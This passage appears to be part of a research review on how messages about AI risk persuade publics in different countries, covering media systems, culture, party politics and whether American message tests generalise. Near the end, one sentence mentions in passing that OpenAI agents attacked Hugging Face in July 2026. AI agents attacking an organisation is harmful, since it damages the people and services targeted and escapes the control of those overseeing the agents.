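Researchers have run more experiments of this kind in China than in other countries outside Europe and the English-speaking world. In *Slowing Down or Adapting to Technological Progress?*, Fan, Ning and He (2024) ran a survey experiment about companies that install robots. Participants supported government action on automation risk more in dangerous workplaces than in ordinary ones. They also preferred training programmes to a robot tax, limits on the number of robots or unemployment benefits. Fan and colleagues explain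 that people support help for workers who seem to deserve it, provided the policy doesn't hold back technology too much. Americans and Canadians also preferred retraining when they read about job losses, so a campaigner could reasonably propose it in all three countries.

Zhang's experiment on AI risk and its messengers imitated ordinary Chinese media more closely. Participants had to look at an invented post from Weibo, a Chinese social network, for 40 seconds, and Zhang measured their trust in AI before and after. The data contain no question about policy, so they could show whether a scientist frightens people more than a company does, but not whether that fear makes people want a law.

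India and Japan seem to appear in only one test of arguments, by Gallego and Kuo. None of these experiments included Brazil or an African country, though researchers there may well have published tests that are hard to find from abroad, in Portuguese, French or other languages. For now, the closest evidence comes from the choices Brazilians and South Africans made in Lundgren and Tallberg's conjoint experiment.

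Surveys of existing opinion can't fill this gap. *Will AI Take My Job?* (2025) finds that education and political ideology are the most consistent predictors of fear of AI-related job loss in Latin America. That fear peaked in 2018, but probably because the question's wording changed and the media paid more attention to the subject. Nigeria would be a particularly useful place to first test the job-loss argument, since about as many Nigerians expect AI to add jobs as expect it to remove them.

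## Political culture and media systems as explanations

Knowing why publics react differently to AI could help campaigners make an educated guess about a country where nobody has tested a message. Researchers have looked for reasons in culture, political regimes, experience with AI, party politics and the news. Most of their explanations are about baseline concern, and nationality accounts for only 5 to 7 percent of the variation in baseline concern in the ISSP survey. Explaining persuasion would require predicting where the same message would change more minds.

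### Discomfort with the unknown

Uncertainty avoidance is the degree to which people in a culture feel threatened by ambiguous or unknown situations. The social psychologist Geert Hofstede scored countries on it from 0 to 100. *Government regulation or industry self-regulation of AI* (Wilczek, Thäsler-Kordonouri and Eder, 2024) compared these scores with the answers of 7,855 people in ten European countries in November 2019. Of the ten, Denmark had the lowest score (23) and Poland the highest (93).

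People in countries with higher scores were more likely to worry that there would be nobody to complain to if AI caused problems, or that responsibility would be unclear, for example after a self-driving car crash. They were not more likely to worry that AI would discriminate. People with any of these worries were more likely to want public policy on AI.

If ambiguity itself frightens people, a loss-of-control message that stresses how little anyone knows about future AI should work better on Poles than on Danes. The difference should be smaller for a message about bank fraud, which is a familiar harm.

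The closest available test doesn't fit an explanation based on uncertainty avoidance. In the job-loss experiment by Battiston and colleagues, the balanced speech, which called the future uncertain, had a clear effect in Italy and almost none in Germany, although the two countries' scores are only ten points apart (75 and 65).

The survey result is also fragile. Before adjustment, uncertainty avoidance had almost no correlation (0.02) with the worry about having nobody to complain to. The link became substantial only after Wilczek and colleagues adjusted for people's characteristics and for media systems. The media-system adjustment grouped the ten countries into five pairs, such as Denmark and Sweden, so the estimate used only differences within pairs. Britain and Ireland both score 35 on uncertainty avoidance, so their pair adds no information. Roughly two thirds of the information comes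 from comparing Czechs (74) with Poles (93), who also differ in many other ways.

Even if the published estimates are correct, the effect on support for public policy on AI is tiny. A country 20 points higher on the index would have about 7 percentage points more people with this worry. Those people are about 8 points more likely to want such policy, so overall support would rise by 0.07 × 8, or about half a point.

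### Democracy and trust in AI

People in more democratic countries tend to be more sceptical of AI. *Democracy and AI Acceptance* (Kiss and Rosa-García, 2025) combined a survey of 48,340 adults in 47 countries with the Economist Intelligence Unit's democracy index, which runs from 0 to 10. After adjustment for age, education, national income and knowledge of AI, people in a country five points higher on the index scored about 0.2 to 0.3 points lower on seven-point scales of how much they accept AI and how trustworthy they think it is. Their trust in AI was also lower, but that difference was no longer statistically significant after the adjustment. Democracy scores from 2017 gave similar results, so AI's effects on democracy since then can't fully explain the pattern.

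Kiss and Rosa-García suggest that people who are used to unexplained decisions by officials may mind less when a machine doesn't explain itself. They also suggest that these people may defer more to authority, or defend the institutions they live under.

The first mechanism implies that the argument "nobody can explain how this system decides" would persuade fewer people in China than in Germany. Deference implies that a warning from the government would persuade more people in China. A message's effect would then depend on who delivers it, which a test with only one messenger could miss. Zhang's experiment in China varied the messenger and included governments, but an experiment in one country can't show whether regime type matters.

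Knowledge of AI may explain much of the link between democracy and acceptance. On its own, the democracy index accounts for 49% of the variation in acceptance between countries. Adding three measures of AI knowledge, skill and training raises this to 88% and shrinks the estimated effect of democracy by about three quarters. The largest model has 11 predictors for only 47 countries, so it can't separate these influences well.

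Democracies also differ widely from one another. In a Pew Research Center survey, 89% of Indians but only 22% of Greeks trusted their own country to regulate AI effectively. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* finds that Southeast Asian countries, which include both democracies and authoritarian states, are consistently the most optimistic about AI and the most trusting of their own governments to regulate it.

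People can accept AI and still want it regulated. In Lundgren and Tallberg's seven-country survey, Chinese respondents were the most optimistic about AI and agreed most strongly that it requires regulation.

### Experience with AI in Germany and the United States

Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2025), in *What do people expect from Artificial Intelligence*, think that opinions about AI settle as a society becomes more involved with it. Where AI is part of daily life and public debate, people who rarely use it pick up much the same views as people who use it often, while personal experience makes more of a difference elsewhere.

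In March 2024 they asked 1,756 Americans and 1,800 Germans how important four features were in choosing an AI service.

| Feature, rated from 1 to 7 | United States | Germany |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate and reliable | 6.02 | 5.14 |
| Prevents harmful content | 5.65 | 5.29 |
| Reduces bias | 5.54 | 4.75 |
| Promotes positive social values | 4.55 | 4.43 |

Americans rated every feature higher than Germans did, but the order of the ratings is more informative because a habit of choosing high numbers wouldn't change it. Americans rated accuracy highest, while Germans rated preventing harm slightly above accuracy.

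As the theory predicts, experience with AI made more difference in Germany. Germans who used AI a lot cared more about these features than Germans who used it little, while frequent and infrequent users in the United States gave similar answers.

The theory suggests that a message should change fewer minds in the United States, where people have already settled on a view, than in Germany. The job-loss experiment doesn't support this, since the pessimistic speech seemed, if anything, to move Americans more than Germans. The theory also suggests that a message's effect should vary more in Germany between people who use AI and people who don't, but this remains untested.

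Americans may also no longer be the more involved public. The American sample came from Prolific and the German one from a different company, which could have exaggerated the gap in AI use. Reuters Institute's *Gen AI and News Report 2025* (2025) found that weekly use of generative AI grew only from 31% to 36% in the United States in a year, while it rose from 15% to 34% in Denmark and from 21% to 51% in Argentina. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch themselves expected national differences to shrink as other countries caught up.

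### When one party owns the issue

A party "owns" an issue when voters associate concern about it with that party. Suppose that in each of two countries, half the readers are on the left and half are on the right. In the first country, voters mostly hear warnings about AI from the left, so a right-wing reader who sees *AI companies are putting your job at risk* may recognise it as something the other side says and discount it. In the second, no party talks about AI, so readers can judge the message only by its content.

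| Country | Effect on left-wing readers | Effect on right-wing readers | Average effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| The left owns the issue | +10 points | −2 points | +4 points |
| No party owns it | +4 points | +4 points | +4 points |

The message has the same average effect in both countries, but in the first, a campaigner who needs votes from both parties would do better to find a conservative messenger. An experiment that reported only averages would not show this difference.

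The polling company Mandate surveyed nearly 14,000 people in the United States, Britain and seven other European countries. According to a commentary in Social Europe, 50% of Americans and 46% of Britons said that AI's effects on society were already negative, compared with 35% of people in continental Europe. Hostility on the left was found mainly in the United States and Britain, where majorities of up to 57% of progressive voters saw AI as harmful. Positive and neutral answers dominated among comparable voters in Hungary, Poland and Spain.

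If the left's hostility makes warnings sound left-wing, the same message should divide American readers by party, but not Polish readers. The text about faked campaign videos seemed to move Democrats further than Republicans towards a ban on powerful AI, which gives some support to the American half of this prediction. No comparable experiment seems to exist in Poland.

A party's supporters can dislike AI without making regulation a partisan cause, though. In Britain, support for regulating AI is equally high among people with left-wing and right-wing views, according to NatCen's *Artificial intelligence* (2025). Germany has party differences too. Supporters of the German Greens and the American Democrats valued the features in Jungherr and Rauchfleisch's survey more than other people did, and the party gap on reducing bias was larger in Germany than in the United States.

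The Anglo-American gap may also have little to do with political parties. Social Europe reports that 63% of Americans would consider a data centre next door bad news, about two to three times the share in the European countries. People may be reacting to drawbacks they can already see. Americans and Britons may also have weaker welfare states to fall back on, although the job-loss experiments gave that explanation only mixed support.

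A second survey confirms the gap and makes it less likely that American parties alone explain it. YouGov's *English-speaking Western countries more negative about AI than Western Europeans* reports that in August 2025, 31–36% of people in Australia, Britain, Canada and the United States expected AI's drawbacks to outweigh its benefits, compared with 14–27% in Denmark, France, Germany, Italy and Spain. Australians and Canadians don't vote for Democrats or Republicans, but they share a language with Americans and can easily follow American news.

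The two surveys differ on how many people are undecided. Social Europe describes continental Europe as undecided because 41–45% of people in Germany, France, Poland, Italy and Hungary gave a neutral answer or didn't know. YouGov found that 33–40% had a neutral view in each of its nine countries, including the English-speaking ones. Campaigners therefore shouldn't assume that more Europeans are undecided and so easier to persuade.

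### Three models of news media

People mostly learn about new dangers from the news, so the way news works in their country could affect which warnings they have heard and whom they believe. In *Comparing Media Systems*, Hallin and Mancini (2004) studied 18 democracies in Western Europe and North America. They compared the newspaper market, the ties between media and parties, the professionalism of journalists and the role of the state, and arrived at three models:

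- In the liberal model, which Hallin and Mancini apply to Britain, Ireland and North America, commercial media and the logic of the market dominate.
- In the democratic corporatist model, found in Germany, the Netherlands and the Nordic countries, strong professional journalism coexists with an active state and important public broadcasters.
- In the polarized pluralist model, found in Italy, Spain, Greece, Portugal and France, the media are highly politicised and journalism is less professionalised.

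Hallin and Mancini weren't writing about AI, but their models suggest who might hear warnings about it, and from whom.

| Model | Likely source of AI warnings | Predicted treatment effect |
|---|---|---|
| Liberal | Whoever makes a good story, such as a company founder who predicts catastrophe | Small for dramatic warnings, because the control group has already heard them |
| Democratic corporatist | Scientists, officials and unions, on channels that people of all parties watch | Similar on the left and the right |
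| Polarized pluralist | Politicians and commentators from the audience's own side | Large if the messenger is on the reader's side, small otherwise |

The three countries in the job-loss experiment happen to each represent a different media system model. The pessimistic speech had its largest estimated effect in Italy and its smallest in Germany, but with only one country per model, we can't tell whether the media caused the difference. A better test would compare left-wing and right-wing readers within each country and vary the politician's party.

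The models also fit some countries poorly. Hallin and Mancini put both the United States and Britain in the liberal group, although the United States has strongly partisan outlets and Britain has a prominent public broadcaster.

Attitudes to AI don't follow the media-system models closely either. The Reuters Institute surveyed about 2,000 people in each of Argentina, Denmark, France, Japan, Britain and the United States, countries chosen partly because their media systems differ. On most questions, people in Argentina and Japan were more positive than people in the other four countries, which together cover all three models.

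In the survey, more people expected AI to worsen their dealings with politicians and the news media than to improve them. For dealings with scientists, the share expecting improvement was 22 points higher than the share expecting them to get worse. If people trust scientists more with AI, they may also trust scientists more to warn about it, but the survey didn't measure that.

National media systems may matter less in future. The *Digital News Report 2026* (Reuters Institute, 2026), which covers 48 markets, found that social media and video networks had overtaken both television and news organisations' own sites as the most widely used way to get news. Press Gazette's *News publishing trends for 2026* reports that the share of people who get news from television fell from 64% in 2021 to 52%. A Dane and an Italian who watch the same video about AI hear the same warning, whichever broadcasters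 their countries have.

### What the news reports about AI risk

*Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) compares news that people in six countries might have read, using English-language articles published between January 2022 and October 2024. A language model found 12,385 articles that described harm from AI and sorted the harms into seven categories. An article could fall into several categories. The table shows the two most common categories.

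| Country | Economic, social and environmental harm | Misuse |
|---|---|---|
| South Africa | 44.6% | 32.5% |
| United States | 37.3% | 31.1% |
| United Kingdom | 36.8% | 38.0% |
| Australia | 34.5% | 38.6% |
| India | 28.9% | 34.5% |
| Israel | 25.1% | 34.9% |

Hallin and Mancini place Britain and the United States in the same media model, but British outlets covered misuse noticeably more often than American ones. These are the only two countries in the study that are among the 18 Hallin and Mancini classified, so the study can't show whether coverage differs between their three models.

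*Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) examined 16,312 articles from 27 countries for mentions of existential risk. It appeared in about 7% of articles overall and 9% in Europe and the Middle East, with the lowest share in Africa. Right-leaning outlets covered it more often than left-leaning ones (9.1% compared with 6.8%), which fits poorly with the idea that fear of AI is mainly a left-wing concern.

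Among American articles about harm from AI, 43% of those in right-wing outlets and 36% of those in left-wing outlets covered misuse, but the two sides disagreed about the culprit. Right-wing outlets warned that the government would use AI to silence conservatives, while left-wing outlets warned that AI would spread far-right propaganda. A warning that powerful people will use AI to control what you read could therefore persuade both sides without naming those people, but naming them would probably lose one side.

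Both studies used only English-language outlets, and mostly articles that were free to read. They provide little evidence about what Germans or Poles read, and even in India and South Africa they leave out news in other languages. The University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama* describes a study that compared newspapers in three languages between 2020 and 2023: the *New York Times*, the Dutch *De Volkskrant* and the Brazilian *Folha de S.Paulo*. The study found more nuanced and critical reporting on AI than earlier accounts had suggested, though one newspaper per country can't represent a media system.

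It is also unclear whether news coverage of a risk makes messages about it more or less persuasive. Britons who have read a lot about deepfakes may find a misuse message easy to believe, or they may learn nothing new from it. Campaigners therefore can't predict whether a misuse message will work in a country just from how often its newspapers cover misuse.

### The missing experiment

No published study seems to have combined a randomised message about AI risk with a measure of culture or media system to see whether the message works better in some kinds of country. Gallego and Kuo tested arguments in six countries with very different regimes and media, but six countries are too few to tell the explanations apart. Sanhueza's experiment in Australia and Canada is similar, but it compares electoral institutions.

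A proper test would need many countries. Suppose researchers repeat the job-loss experiment with about 2,000 people per country, which gives each national effect a standard error of about 2.1 points, and the true effects vary between countries with a standard deviation of 2 points for reasons unrelated to culture. The measured effects would then have an unexplained standard deviation of √(2.1² + 2²), or about 2.9 points.

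With ten countries, the researchers would have an 80% chance of detecting a link between uncertainty avoidance and the size of the effect only if the effect were about 3 points larger in a country one standard deviation higher on the index. That difference is nearly half the average effect of the pessimistic speech. With 30 countries and 60,000 people, they could detect a link about half as strong.

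Testing the mechanisms inside a few countries would be much cheaper. Before showing people a message, researchers could ask how uncomfortable they are with ambiguity and where they get their news. They could then randomly vary whether a scientist, a left-wing politician or a right-wing politician delivers the message. If the politician's party matters in the United States and Italy but not in Germany, party ownership or media systems might explain the difference. If people who dislike ambiguity react no more strongly than others in their country, uncertainty avoidance is unlikely to explain why Poles and Danes react differently.

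## Whether American results can be relied on in other countries

Suppose a campaigner in Warsaw reads that warnings about jobs work best on Americans. To rely on that result in Poland, the campaigner has to accept five premises:

1. The effect is real, so the message did persuade Americans.
2. The message means the same thing in Poland.
3. The conditions that made it work in the United States are also present in Poland.
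4. The outcome that the researchers measured matters in Poland.
5. Nothing relevant has changed since the fieldwork.

Someone can be fairly sure of each premise and still have a lot of doubt that all five are true. If each has a 90% chance of being true, independently of the others, the chance that all five are true is 59% (0.9⁵). At 80% each, it is 33%. If a premise is false, the message might still work in Poland, but the American result would no longer be a good reason to expect it to.

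Trippenbach and colleagues make a useful test case, because their advice to campaigners draws on European as well as American data.

### What the five-country survey supports

Only Americans ranked the messages, on 20 and 21 October 2025. The European data come from a separate survey that the Seismic Foundation, where two of the researchers work, ran in June 2025. That survey covered about 10,000 people in the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. A hurried reader could easily think the ranking applies to all five countries.

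| Conclusion | Source of the evidence |
|---|---|
| People consider AI a less important problem than war, climate change or unemployment | Five countries |
| 57% worry about AI's effect on jobs and 60% about its effect on relationships | Five countries |
| Some groups combine worry about AI with readiness for civic action | Five countries |
| Messages about jobs and children do best | United States only |
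| Messages about existential risk do worst | United States only |
| The groups ready for action respond best to messages about jobs and children | No direct test |

To find the groups, Seismic asked people to place themselves between fifteen pairs of opposing statements. It combined answers that tended to go together, then used a statistical model to sort people from all five countries into 20 groups. Trippenbach and colleagues recommend two of them to campaigners. "Tech-Positive Urbanites" use AI a lot but fear for their own jobs, while "World Guardians" are somewhat older and wealthier, and worry about society as a whole.

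An average group has about 500 members, or 100 per country if they are evenly spread. A percentage based on 100 Poles has a margin of error of about 10 points. Seismic also singled out groups partly because they scored high on worry and civic action, and groups chosen for extreme scores usually score closer to average in a new sample.

The message test compared Americans by age, sex and vote, but not by these groups. A job-loss message isn't the obvious choice for World Guardians, because they feel their own jobs are relatively safe, while 57% of them worry about AI making decisions in warfare.

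### Whether the American effect is real

Chance has little effect on the American ranking. Each message appeared about 3,500 times, so if the choices are independent, each score has a standard error of only about 0.01 on a scale from −1 to 1. Wording matters more, as the weak mental-health message showed. But the three messages about children got similar scores, so that theme's high rank probably depends little on wording.

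Trippenbach and colleagues' summary states that existential risk did worst "across all demographics", but among 18- to 24-year-olds it came fourth out of six.

The lack of a control group is still the larger problem, but Trippenbach and colleagues' focus groups also give a reason to doubt the winning theme, jobs. Participants cared about jobs but rarely connected the risk to their own job with politics, and they often thought it was up to them to retrain.

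Even findings from proper experiments often fail to replicate. *Many Labs 2* (Klein, Vianello, O'Donnell and colleagues, 2018) tried to replicate 28 published psychological findings with 15,305 people in 36 countries and territories. Only 15 (54%) produced a statistically significant effect in the original direction. Each test used about half of the project's 125 samples, so having too few participants is unlikely to explain the failures. A campaigner in Poland, for example, should therefore check whether anyone has replicated an American result in America before asking whether Poles respond differently.

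### Whether the message means the same there

When a text doesn't name a country, some readers imagine a specific one, just as they do with an unnamed culprit. *Thinking Generically and Specifically in International Relations Survey Experiments* (2023) examined what people in Brazil, China, Sweden, Japan and Ukraine imagine when a text about war leaves a country unnamed. About 20% thought of specific countries, although the researchers had encouraged them to think in general terms.

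A message about "AI companies" is similarly ambiguous. For Americans, the phrase means nearly the same thing as "US AI technology companies", but a Briton who reads it may or may not think of America. Diffusion's *What the UK public thinks about AI* describes a survey of 2,911 British adults between 27 November and 19 December 2025. Net favourability (favourable minus unfavourable opinion) was −24 points for "AI companies" and −33 for "US AI technology companies".

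Replacing one nationality with another can also change how people receive a message. Diffusion's job-loss message had a patriotic opening about British workers. In focus groups, most participants agreed with the message's substance, but many of the professionals disliked the opening. One of them, a political historian, thought the right-wing populist party Reform UK would use the same language, and use it better. An American campaigner who praises American workers may remind people of a different party, or may not remind them of any party.

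### Whether the same conditions are present

Trippenbach and colleagues link the success of the jobs theme to American inflation and living costs. When their focus groups discussed children, participants kept mentioning Sewell Setzer and Adam Raine, two American teenagers whose suicides had been in the news because of their conversations with chatbots. Prices and news stories differ from country to country, so these explanations give little reason to expect the same themes to be the most persuasive in Poland.

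Trippenbach and colleagues give a more general explanation for why arguments about existential risk fail to persuade. They say people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth and find it hard to engage with dangers unlike anything in their own lives. If this is right, extinction should be more likely to rank last in other countries than jobs are to rank first. The researchers concede that they have no direct experimental evidence that these mechanisms apply to AI.

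The British results fit this prediction fairly well. Diffusion played people recordings of five messages about AI policy. As they listened, they moved a slider between 0 and 100 to show how persuasive they found each message, starting at 50 and moving it at least every two seconds. After ten seconds, the score was 53.9 for a message about keeping AI under human control in the long term, and between 61.4 and 62.5 for the other four. The long-term control message also finished lowest, at 66.1. The argument about extinction also came last in Social Change Lab's British trial.

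The top-ranked messages differed between the British and American tests. When people rated Diffusion's messages again after listening, protecting artists' and writers' copyright came first (75.4), followed by an independent AI regulator (72.7) and workers (72.2). In Social Change Lab's trial, environmental harm came first, ahead of job loss. The American test's six themes did not include copyright or the environment. A British campaigner who followed the American ranking would therefore have chosen a decent message about jobs and missed a better one. Diffusion did not test a message about children, the other American winner, so that result remains unconfirmed.

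Diffusion explains the British ranking by arguing that messages succeed when they name a culprit, a concrete harm and a remedy. Five messages that also differed in subject are too few to establish this. A better test would use two versions of each message, one that names a culprit and one that doesn't.

The survey also included an experiment in which Diffusion randomly assigned people to one of three versions of a question about regulating AI: a neutral one, one about dependence on the United States and one about competition with China. Compared with the neutral version, the one about dependence raised support for regulation by 10 points and the one about China raised it by 2. With about 970 people per version, the 8-point gap has a standard error of roughly 2 points, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. This is some of the best available evidence that the dependence argument persuades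 people in Britain.

Mentioning China had a stronger effect in an American survey, though on a different question. Diffusion's *What Californians think about AI* surveyed 1,400 people between 29 April and 8 May 2025. It asked how important it was for America to advance AI. The share who thought it important exceeded the share who didn't by 20 points, and by 35 points when the question added "before China does". A Californian campaigner might reasonably worry that mentioning China will help opponents of regulation, but in Britain it seems to have little effect either way.

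### Whether the measured outcome matters there

In the British test, a message promising innovation and growth was the most popular after ten seconds but scored lowest in the later rating, at 67.1. The long-term risk message therefore scored higher than that, and was at most about 5 points behind the workers message. Among the fifth of the public that Diffusion calls "Alarmed Populists", the long-term risk message scored 77, close to the 79 for workers.

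The immediate reactions are probably more useful to a campaigner who uses posters, while the later ratings are probably more useful to one who speaks at public meetings. Neither measures whether people changed their opinions about AI.

Trippenbach and colleagues studied which messages would make Americans act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a local representative. In Germany, France and Poland, many of the rules for AI come from the European Union, so pressure on a local politician may have less effect there, even if a message produces just as much of it.

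Even within the United States, support for a policy may also be a poor guide to whether slogans about it will persuade people. In experiments on job loss by Magistro and others, Americans preferred retraining to other policies. But Diffusion reports that promises to "retrain workers for the AI future" tended to backfire in California, because voters heard them as confirmation that job losses were coming. These promises did worse than messages that companies should be penalized for automating irresponsibly.

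### Whether anything has changed since

Adam Raine's death became news in August 2025, after Seismic's five-country survey but before the American message test. Worldwide searches for "AI suicide" jumped that month. Some of the American enthusiasm for messages about children may therefore come from a story the Europeans hadn't yet heard when Seismic surveyed them.

TechEquity's *How Californians Feel About AI* (2025) found that 55% of Californians were more concerned than excited about the future of AI and 48% thought it was advancing too fast. The British figures were 69% and 65%, but Diffusion collected them about seven months later, so the timing may explain part of the gap.

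Peyton, Huber and Coppock (2022), in *The Generalizability of Online Experiments Conducted During the COVID-19 Pandemic*, point out that a crisis can make experiments harder to generalize from, because people may react differently to the same text or different people may take part. The American and British message tests took place before OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, so they may understate how persuasive a warning about loss of control would be now.

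### How often survey experiments travel

The most encouraging evidence comes from foreign policy research. In *The Generalizability of IR Experiments beyond the United States*, Bassan-Nygate, Renshon and colleagues (2024) repeated four American experiments in Brazil, Germany, India, Israel, Japan, Nigeria and the United States. They recruited about 3,000 attentive people per country in January and February 2023 and used the same texts and questions everywhere.

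| What the experiment tests | Countries with a clear effect in the expected direction | Average effect compared with the original |
|---|---|---|
| Whether people punish leaders who threaten force and then back down | 7 of 7 | About half |
| Whether people are less willing to attack a democracy | 5 of 7 | About half |
| Whether international law affects public opinion | 5 of 7 | Similar |
| Whether people want to treat foreign investors as the investors' country treats theirs | 7 of 7 | About two thirds |

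The text did not have a clear effect in the wrong direction in any of the 28 combinations of experiment and country. The American results from 2023 also agreed with the original experiments, the oldest from 2007, so some effects last a long time.

A campaigner who relied on the original American results would usually have expected too large an effect in other countries. This may have little to do with differences between countries, because the first published results on a question often overstate the effect.

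Bassan-Nygate and colleagues deliberately chose experiments with robust effects in the United States, which made them more likely to replicate abroad. In *Many Labs 2*, by contrast, nearly half of the findings failed to replicate. The two projects are compatible if well-established American effects usually hold in other countries.

Klein and colleagues also found little difference between Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic cultures and others. The size of an effect depended more on which finding they were repeating than on who took part or where. Schimmelpfennig, Spicer and colleagues, in *The Moderating Role of Culture in the Generalizability of Psychological Phenomena*, object that this was a weak test of whether culture matters. Thirty-nine percent of the participants were in the United States, and most came from universities or an online work platform. Educated people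 in other countries tend to be culturally closer to Americans than their compatriots are.

The same objection applies to most AI surveys, since they use online panels. It applies less to the foreign-policy experiments, whose participants were also online, because the foreign samples differed significantly from the American one in 33 of 36 comparisons of characteristics such as age, education and ideology.

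Bassan-Nygate and colleagues think the effects carried over to other countries because different kinds of people reacted to each text in much the same way. If a text shifts the views of both hawks and doves in the same direction in one country, it will also shift views that way in a country with more hawks. They found systematic differences in how people reacted in only 9 of the 28 combinations they tested, although the samples may have been too small to reveal subtle ones.

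A fifth experiment tested whether people approve more of a leader who threatens force than of one who stays out of a conflict. Hawks tended to approve more of the leader who made the threat and doves less, so the average effect varied by country. It was positive in three countries, negative in two and unclear in two.

The California question about China looks like this fifth experiment. Mentioning China reduced the lead for "important" by 33 points among "Market Optimists" (14% of Californians) and raised it by 41 points among "Alarmed Populists" (19%). Together, the two groups moved the state's average by 0.19 × 41 − 0.14 × 33, or about +3 points. In a country with 25% Market Optimists and 10% Alarmed Populists, the same reactions would move the average by 0.10 × 41 − 0.25 × 33, or about −4 points, so the message would backfire among these two groups combined.

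Before using an American message abroad, it makes sense to check whether it shifted opinion in the same direction among young and old Americans, or among those on the left and right. If it did, the result is more likely to hold in other countries.

### Choosing countries for their differences

If a message worked in the United States, testing it in Canada gives little evidence of whether it would work in Nigeria. Egami and Hartman recommend purposive variation, which means choosing countries that differ in the factors that might change the effect. Bassan-Nygate and colleagues chose seven democracies, favouring large economies and taking one country from each major region. They then checked that the seven differed enough in military spending, age of democracy and human rights treaties ratified.

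India was an exception, as people there were just as willing to attack a democracy as a dictatorship. The researchers had measured support for democratic norms because they expected it to matter, and it was weakest in the Indian sample. They suspect that this partly explains the result, along with India's history of conflict with Pakistan, which has often been a democracy.

Egami and Hartman's sign-generalization test estimates the number of countries in which an effect has the expected direction. Suppose researchers test a job-loss message in five countries, chosen because they differ in how much people worry about jobs and how much help people can expect from the state. Each effect has a standard error of 2.1 points. The one-sided p-value for each country is the probability of an effect at least as positive as the one observed if the message did nothing.

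| Country | Invented effect in points | One-sided p-value | Multiplied by | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | +6.7 | 0.0007 | 5 | 0.004 |
| United States | +6.0 | 0.002 | 4 | 0.009 |
| Philippines | +5.2 | 0.007 | 3 | 0.020 |
| Finland | +4.4 | 0.018 | 2 | 0.036 |
| Nigeria | +1.2 | 0.284 | 1 | 0.284 |

The researchers sort the p-values from smallest to largest. To claim that the message works in at least r of k countries, they calculate

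adjusted p = (k − r + 1) × the r-th smallest p-value

Here the fourth adjusted p-value is below 0.05 and the fifth is not, so the message works in at least four of the five countries. The multiplication allows for luck. If the message really worked in only three countries, each of the other two would have a chance of producing a low p-value by accident, so the risk of wrongly counting a fourth is up to twice as high. With an effect of 3.8 points, Finland would have had a p-value of 0.035, which looks significant alone, but the adjusted value of 0.07 would have reduced the claim to three countries. (In the real three-country job-loss experiment, the pessimistic speech passes this test for two countries, Italy and the United States.)

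To draw conclusions about a sixth country, the researchers need what Egami and Hartman call the range assumption, which is that the true effect there lies between the smallest and largest true effects in the countries they tested. Under this assumption, a message that works in all the tested countries also works in the sixth. Nobody can verify the assumption without running the experiment there, but it is more plausible when the tested countries are very different from one another. In the example, Nigeria's true effect might be zero or negative, so the researchers can't conclude that the message works in the sixth country.

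Campaigners choosing between two messages can apply the same test to the difference in their effects. Researchers would show half of each national sample the job-loss message and the other half the extinction message, then ask everyone the same question. With 2,000 people per country, the difference would have a standard error of at most 2.2 points, which gives about an 80% chance of detecting a 5.5-point gap in any one country, before the adjustment.

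Covering five countries would take 10,000 people, the same number as in Seismic's survey. Seismic's five countries are all fairly rich Western democracies. Replacing France and Germany with Nigeria and the Philippines would make the result a better guide to the rest of the world, but provide less information about Europe.
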